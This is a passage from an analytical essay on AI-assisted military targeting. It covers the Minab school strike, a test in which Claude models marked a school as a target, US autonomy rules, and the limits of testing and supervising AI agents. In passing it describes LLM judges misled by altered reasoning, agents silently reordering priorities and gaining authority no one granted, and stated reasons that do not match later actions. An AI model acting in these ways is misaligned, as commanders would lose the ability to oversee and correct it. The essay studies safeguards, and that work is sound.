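The wrong entry was years older than the list. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg criticized some people at Centcom for expecting Maven to flag old information or contradictions, and so presumably looking less hard themselves. They did not claim that AI invented the target, and they could not explain where the expectation came from. People who knew Palantir's contracts said the government was responsible for the quality of the data, but that users of such software often come to believe it does more than the contract requires.

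That would be an error of omission. It fits the laboratory findings on supervisors, but the public evidence for it is a few sentences from anonymous officials. Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg it had already caught some anomalies. The feature may well help, but it could also strengthen the expectation that the software will catch every problem.

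Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, quoted in ABNA24's *US senator calls for stronger human oversight of military AI*, said there was no reason to believe that AI had played a part in targeting in the war, but that she needed to know for certain. Her first statement is hard to reconcile with Cooper's video and Stanley's demonstration, unless she meant that no machine made the final choice. Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026) reports that Iran's envoy, Gholamhossein Darzi, told the Security Council on 24 November that the United States had used Maven and Claude to analyse intelligence, rank targets and supply coordinates. Darzi represents a party to the war and cited published reports, so his speech adds no new evidence.

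IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) describes a test by Vals, a company that evaluates AI models. Researchers gave models satellite photographs of the area from 2024 and 2025, with the wall visible, and asked them to mark military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 per cent of trials, more often than any other model, and in 72 per cent when it was told that the pictures came from a video game. These results are not evidence about the strike. Anthropic called them unacceptable and said current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

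According to Reuters, Anthropic unveiled that model in September 2026, so it cannot have been used in the February strike. The researchers also asked the models for targets, sometimes up to three, which encourages a model to find some. They counted any box that covered the school, which may have included a large box around the neighbouring base. But the models had newer images than Centcom is said to have used, so an army that updated its images and left a model to interpret them might have made the same mistake.

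A slower process might not have saved the school in Minab. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after the military had watched their car for about eight hours. The watchers believed the driver was a terrorist and interpreted what they saw to fit that belief. In Minab, the causes included old data, haste, missing staff and trust in the software, and nobody can tell from a single case which of them was decisive.

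### The hearing of 16 September

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) announced a hearing on these questions. The commission is a group of House members that examines human rights but cannot pass laws. It invited Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, Joe Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston, and witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, but nobody from Centcom or Palantir.

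Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses doubted whether human approval is enough to keep people in control. One remark was that decision times in Ukraine had fallen from hours to minutes. The headline's distinction between approving and authenticating is useful. An officer approves a target by confirming that the proposal is in order, which may take seconds. To authenticate it, the officer has to establish that the record identifies the building correctly, which for the school meant finding an image or a note that was not in the proposal.

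The witnesses spoke one day before the UN mission published its findings and a few days before the Los Angeles Times carried the officials' account, so they could not draw on either. Their testimony is informed argument and does not show how US officers reviewed particular targets. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer had drawn a similar lesson much earlier, saying the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

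In March, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth to ask whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified it. The answers would distinguish what the software recommended from what people checked, but the Pentagon's public statements do not provide them.

### Whether the level above became faster

The speeds reported from trials and wars describe different pieces of work, and the largest of them are not the best documented.

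| Case | Work that became faster | Reported change | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Convergence | Passing a target from sensor to shooter | 20 min to 20 s | US Army |
| DASH | Drafting a plan | 19 min to about 2 min | US Air Force |
| Gaza | Producing targets | 50 a year to 100 a day | Former head of the Israeli forces |
| Ukraine | Assigning a gun to a target | 20 min to 1 min | The Times of London |
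| Iran | Preparing a list of targets | Hours to minutes | Unnamed US officials |

Only the last row clearly reaches the operational level, because the list determined what a whole campaign would attack first. The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming attack that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, so Centcom's staff had less time to settle the targets. The administration had set its subordinates a deadline, but there is no sign that it had shortened the time it needed to notice and correct a mistake.

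Another cycle, the revision of target records, had hardly progressed. Analysts are supposed to update these records as buildings change, but at Minab nearly seven years passed between the analyst's 2019 note and the strike. Software that compiles a target list in minutes relies on the output of these slower cycles, so compiling the list even faster would not have brought the note into the database any sooner.

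After the strike, information moved upwards quickly at first, and some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that the missiles were American. The inquiry began in March, and officials told Bloomberg in September that it had been almost complete for several months. Meanwhile, US forces began another series of attacks in July. Centcom may have changed its procedures privately, and Palantir did change its software, but outsiders cannot check whether the same weakness remained.

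Congress, which funds the war, had even less information. A Pentagon memo of 3 March ended support for congressional visits to Centcom's region unless Hegseth personally approved them, according to 72news.ru, citing The Atlantic. The Pentagon refused Senator Chris Murphy's request to see the base in Qatar that houses Centcom's regional headquarters. Hegseth and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff stopped holding regular press conferences after early May. In November, Trump was considering new strikes on Iran, and the Pentagon had asked for another $67 billion.

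## Rules, testing and safeguards for automated command

The Pentagon has not published a report on the Minab strike, but some of its rules for automated weapons are public. Rules and test records are evidence of what an armed force requires of its people and can verify about its machines, but they cannot show whether a crew followed the rules in a particular strike.

### Who exercises judgement under US rules

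The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (current version 2023). It classifies weapons by who selects the target. Once a person has activated it, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further help. An operator-supervised weapon can do the same, but a person watches and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

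Any class of weapon must be designed to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that the phrase has no formal definition. US diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. That is reasonable, since a ship's crew with 50 seconds before impact cannot make decisions the way a drone crew with ten minutes can. But it is hard to test whether a weapon meets a standard that sets no minimum time or information.

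The directive also leaves open which level of command supplies the judgement. Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that anyone who authorises or directs the use of such a weapon, or operates it, must act with care and within the law. This duty applies both to a general who approves an operation in the morning and to a crew at a console that night, so most of the judgement may come hours before the launch.

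Just Security describes a case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that seem to belong to the formation. If they may, the software is choosing targets that no human selected individually; otherwise, the brigade's approval no longer applies when the drones arrive.

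A weapon's class can also change without any change to the machine. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. An army could remove that step by changing its procedures.

The directive does not cover some systems. Other policies govern cyber capabilities, for example, according to Michael Horowitz, who then ran the responsible Pentagon office, in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Senior officials oversee the weapons the directive covers, from development to use. But the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the policy to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell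 how often a review has stopped or changed one.

### The revision and the new targeting doctrine

On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, also keeps commanders accountable for their obligations "at every level of command". The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text appears to have become public by early December.

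Observers disagree about whether the memorandum loosens or tightens oversight. DefenseScoop describes it as reversing several Biden-era oversight requirements. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes a more cautious policy after a period in which technology companies faced relatively few restrictions. Both readings have some support, because the memorandum orders both faster adoption of AI and regular reviews. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) expressed concern about any revision that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Accountability at every level would not address that concern, because holding officers responsible after a strike does not give them more time to stop it.

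The department's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents at both the operational and tactical levels, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. On 9 January, Hegseth also told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Under such contracts, a supplier's own restrictions are no longer a separate check, so only the law and the military's policies limit how the models are used.

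A few days after the strategy appeared, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language. Davidovic describes how a language-model agent might handle such an order. If told to maintain air superiority over a sector, it could set itself tasks in reconnaissance, identification and interception, and reorder them as soon as a new radar track appeared. The agent would take over the staff officers' job of turning the commander's aim into tasks for the units below, and those units could receive their tasks without anyone reviewing them first.

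The joint targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026 but did not publish, comes closest to covering this kind of software. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes passages from it. The doctrine describes current practice, in which a human initiates actions, and future systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". People would move from being in the loop to being on the loop. According to the doctrine, the speed of future war may also require completely autonomous systems.

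The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing the present, while the doctrine's passage on monitoring describes the future, so the two do not conflict.

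### Nuclear weapons and the United Nations talks

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is a political one that covers a single decision at the strategic level and provides no way to check compliance. A president could make that decision personally after reading a warning compiled by software and still comply. The United States had gone further in its 2022 nuclear policy review, promising to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as to carrying it out. That wording matters for nested cycles because it also covers the people who check a warning before it reaches the president.

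The United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons concern the tactical level. The UN had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026, but governments were still working on a definition of these weapons that September, when they agreed on its basic elements. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November was to consider the next steps.

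A Russian drone strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July shows why the definition is difficult. Operators reportedly directed the drone towards the station, and its software then appears to have picked out what it classified as propane tanks. Three civilians died. Whether a human or the software selected the target depends on whether the target was the station or the tanks.

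The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, notes that a system using AI only for intelligence analysis does not necessarily count as an autonomous weapon. A program that compiles a list of 1,000 targets for people to approve would probably fall outside a treaty that defined autonomous weapons this way.

| Text | Where humans exercise judgement | Decision-support software | Links between levels |
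|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | With whoever authorises, directs or operates the weapon | Unclear for AI agents | No specific rule |
| Targeting doctrine of April 2026 | With the commander responsible for an area | Covered, with warnings | Not known, as the full text is not public |
| US–Chinese statement of 2024 | At the top, over nuclear use | Not covered | Not covered |
| UN talks | In selecting and attacking a target | Probably outside if it only analyses | Not covered |

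None of the public texts appears to guarantee that a higher headquarters will have time to intervene, or to limit how often software may change the orders of the units below it. Davidovic considers a ban on using language-model agents to combine sensor data and manage battles, but rejects it as unrealistic.

### What 240 test practices take for granted

Even a precise rule helps only if someone can test whether a system obeys it. Richard and colleagues identified 240 practices in 26 public documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. They then worked out what each practice assumes about the system being tested, and found eight assumptions that hold less well for AI agents.

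Richard and colleagues say the decision to trust a system depends on a claim, evidence and an argument that connects them. The claim might be that an agent ranks targets as its commander intends, and the evidence might be 200 successful trials. The argument has to explain why success in those trials predicts success in the field. Richard and colleagues think that, of the three, agents weaken the argument most. An army may therefore carry out every test its rules require and still not know how the system will behave.

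The military examples in the table are mostly simplified from theirs.

| What testers usually assume | How an AI agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into classes and sample each | Moving a repair unit and removing the unit that protects an attack both count as "reassign a unit" |
| They know the inputs beforehand | The agent chooses which sensors and databases to consult |
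| The system's connections stay fixed | An ally's system joins after the tests |
| Repeated trials come from one stable process | Two staffs enter the same problem and receive different plans |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory grows from one watch to the next while its software stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its own priorities |
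| Tests of the parts help predict the whole | Separate plans for supplies and strikes assume different timetables |
| A human can supervise | Proposals arrive at the machine's pace and approval becomes routine |

Even without these difficulties, testing requires many trials. Suppose a commander wants 95 per cent confidence that an agent breaks a certain rule no more than once in 1,000 acts. Testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without a single breach. An agent that broke the rule at that maximum rate and acted 4,320 times a day would still break it about four times a day. If the agent's memory changed during the trials, the first thousand results might be poor evidence of how it would behave by the end.

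### One system across three levels

In one of the five scenarios that Richard and colleagues describe, a single system covers the whole chain of command. It translates strategic direction into guidance for the operational and tactical levels, allocates resources among them, and reports tactical events that need attention higher up. Agents at each echelon exchange summaries in ordinary language. The system adjusts priorities as the situation changes, without waiting for a request.

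A changed priority is dangerous because of its effects further down the chain of command. Suppose the theatre headquarters has ranked launchers above bridges, and the system reverses the ranking. A division's drones receive new tasks, and the crew watching the lorry has to leave for a bridge. There may be a good reason, such as a fresh report that the enemy is about to cross the river, or the system may have misread a commander's remark about the importance of the crossing. The order is the same in both cases, so neither the crew nor a tester who looks only at the order can tell which cause produced it.

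When an automated system sets a new priority, it triggers further changes at each echelon below, and the commander may find it hard to see which assumption started them. Richard and colleagues regard setting priorities in response to events as part of control, so in their view the system has gained authority to decide without anyone formally granting it. Requiring the system to record its reason for the new priority would help, though the reasons that language models gave in wargames did not always match what they did next.

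### What tests can still establish

Richard and colleagues think narrower claims remain possible. Testers could certify an agent for one role under stated conditions instead of for "battle management". Makers of self-driving cars similarly declare the weather, roads and speeds for which they designed a car. This is harder in war because the enemy has an interest in creating conditions outside those declared.

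Testers can also judge the steps an agent took as well as its final plan. An agent may produce an acceptable plan after using the wrong tool or taking an action it could not reverse. Since nobody can read thousands of records of these steps, researchers have tried using language models as judges. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. They conclude that such judges are better for finding cases worth examining than for certifying a system.

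Some evidence can come only from use in the field, so an army would have to keep testing a system after fielding it and give each result an expiry date, which would take staff and time. The Pentagon also wants evidence from use, but to decide which autonomous systems to expand. In MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, two officials write that it will base these decisions on competitions, exercises and combat performance. Combat is a realistic test, but it is a poor way to find errors that nobody recognises. For example, a system credited with destroying ten launchers might look successful even if three of the targets were cranes.

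Richard and colleagues acknowledge important limits to their review. They saw only public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. They mostly inferred the weaknesses from the properties of agents and of test methods, and did no empirical testing. Methods borrowed from cars, aviation or medicine remain untested in military command. The assessment also leaves out human supervision. The review is therefore good evidence that the public test methods leave gaps, but it doesn't show how often a fielded agent would fail because of those gaps.

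### Confidence thresholds

Several proposed safeguards try to control a system without predicting everything it might do. Sam White of the US Army War College proposes one set in *Untying the OODA Loop* (2026), an article for the college's online journal. White argues that automation is turning Boyd's loop into a straight line from prediction to action. Software forecasts an event, attaches a confidence score and acts once the score passes a threshold that a human set beforehand. In White's view, defensive systems such as Aegis and Iron Dome already work this way.

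White wants commanders to demand near-certainty in a tense crisis short of war and to accept less during a fast attack on their own forces. A simple calculation shows why. Let H be the harm done by acting against something harmless, and B the harm done by failing to act against a real threat. Acting does less expected harm than waiting if the probability p that the threat is real satisfies

p > H / (H + B)

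If a missed missile would do nine times as much harm as a mistaken shot, the threshold is 10 per cent. If a mistaken strike near a border would do 99 times as much harm as a missed launcher, it is 99 per cent. A drone crew and its government may disagree about H, the harm from a mistaken strike, because the crew considers the people near the lorry, while the government also considers the neighbouring state. If the government helps to set the threshold, its concern about that state affects tactical decisions it has no time to review.

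Checking a confidence threshold adds almost no delay, but a high threshold makes the system wait for more data or miss some real targets. The threshold also fails if the confidence score is wrong. The Air Force program that was right about 25 per cent of the time reported about 90 per cent confidence, so an 85 per cent threshold would have let through its identifications even though about three quarters were false. A reader commenting on White's article objected that a confidence score reflects old choices about training data and expected enemy behaviour.

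White partly addresses this by proposing that special teams try to deceive their own side's systems before an enemy does. He also wants random audits in which staff reconstruct by hand how a machine arrived at its plan. These measures take staff time but need not slow a strike. White reports no tests of them, so for now they are reasonable suggestions from a practitioner.

### Automatic pauses

White also proposes circuit breakers that alert commanders to possible deception. A system would wait or take a defensive posture by default when it is uncertain. The five-second pause in futures trading in 2010 suggests that even a short stop can help, but the exchange could stop buyers and sellers together, while an army can stop only its own weapons unless its opponent has agreed to stop too.

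The drawbacks of a pause depend on what triggers it. A fixed delay before every launch is too slow for missile defence. A rule that stops the system after, say, five strikes in ten minutes has no effect on a quiet day, but takes effect during a heavy attack, when a pause is most dangerous for the crew. An enemy who learned the rule could also send decoys to trigger it.

Someone also has to end the pause. The 2003 Patriot launch at an F/A-18 suggests that a pause is safer if the command that ends it cannot also fire the weapon.

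### Limits that software can enforce

Commanders can set limits before the fighting starts, and a separate program can enforce them by checking each action the automated system proposes before it takes effect. In one design that Richard and colleagues describe, engineers formally prove beforehand that a written policy meets certain requirements. During operation, the checker only compares each proposed action with that policy, which is much quicker than the proof and so adds little delay in battle.

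An enforcement program can apply a rule such as "no strike within five kilometres of the border", but not "avoid provoking the neighbour", which gives it nothing exact to compare. Even an exact rule depends on correct data. A ban on striking schools would not have protected the school in Minab if the database listed the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The closest practice in operational use is on Aegis ships, where a review board approves packages of automated behaviour before a deployment, but published descriptions of the board do not measure how many errors it prevents. Richard and colleagues note that researchers have tested enforcement programs under only a narrow range of conditions.

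A limit could also apply to the link between levels. For example, software could be allowed to suggest new priorities at any time but to change a lower echelon's priorities only once every few hours, unless a human approved an exception. Units would then have time to carry out one order before the next arrived, as time-scale separation requires. The drawback is that a delayed order could leave a crew watching a lorry while the enemy crossed the bridge. Control engineers have tested the principle thoroughly in machines, but nobody seems to have tested such a rule in a headquarters.

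### Separate information for higher levels

Higher commanders can catch an error more easily if they have a source of information other than the level that made it. The accident record supports this proposal better than most others, because NORAD's officers had such a source in 1979 and Admiral Less did not when he approved the Vincennes's plan.

NORAD's check took about six minutes, which is too long for missile defence but short compared with the time it takes to prepare a target list. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could compare proposed targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for people to examine. If it flagged 5 per cent of 1,000 targets, and each took five minutes to examine, the examination would take a little over four hours, instead of 83 hours for all 1,000. The software would still miss any building that the public map also showed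 wrongly.

An agent that chooses its own sources could undermine this safeguard. In another scenario from Richard and colleagues, a system maintains a picture of the sea for a group of ships and decides which radars to consult. It also passes its past inferences and real observations to the next watch without distinguishing between them. An officer who asks this system for confirmation is not getting a second source. Someone other than the system has to choose the sensor for the check, and the report has to show which entries are inferences.

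### Moving the human with the risk

Annett and Giordano would vary the human role with the mission and the risk. The second part of their essay describes five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, software gathers data and a person decides. In the middle, software carries out limited tasks and a person reviews its work at set points. At the highest, software adapts by itself, and people control it through tests and limits applied beforehand. They recommend requiring a human decision whenever an operation reaches a defined escalation threshold, and keeping records that others can audit afterwards.

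This would concentrate delay where a mistake matters most. A crew could fire quickly at a missile but would need approval for a strike near the border. However, a person or software has to recognise when a strike reaches the threshold. If software classifies the risk and also misidentifies the crane, it may let the strike skip the check that could have stopped it.

Annett and Giordano would involve humans more deeply when risk is high and give machines more autonomy when time is short. They don't explain what to do when both apply, as in a missile attack during a nuclear crisis. Changing the level of human involvement during an operation is also risky, because experiments show that people who have been watching a machine often perform poorly when they take over. Annett and Giordano argue for their proposal but report no trial results. An army could test it by measuring how quickly and accurately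 a staff moves from one level of involvement to another.

### Crisis channels between states

The other safeguards work within one side's chain of command, but a direct line between governments connects both sides. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, so that leaders could explain an accident before the other side responded. Such a line does not slow either side's weapons, and governments need time to find out what happened, agree on a message and wait for an answer. They may have enough time after a single mistaken strike, but probably not once automated forces are exchanging fire every few minutes.

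Messages sent over a crisis channel can also be wrong. If the United States had used a direct line in the first hours after the Vincennes fired, it would have passed on its own ship's error and might have lost credibility when the truth emerged. A crisis channel therefore works better if the government using it has a separate way to check what its forces report.

States can agree on some rules before a crisis. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union adopted rules for how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other at sea, and some analysts have suggested similar rules for autonomous vehicles. Governments could tell each other where armed drones patrol, or agree that such drones will not fire first in certain waters. They would give up some secrecy and freedom of action. A neighbour could see whether a drone stayed out of an agreed area, but not whether its software needed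 human approval to fire.
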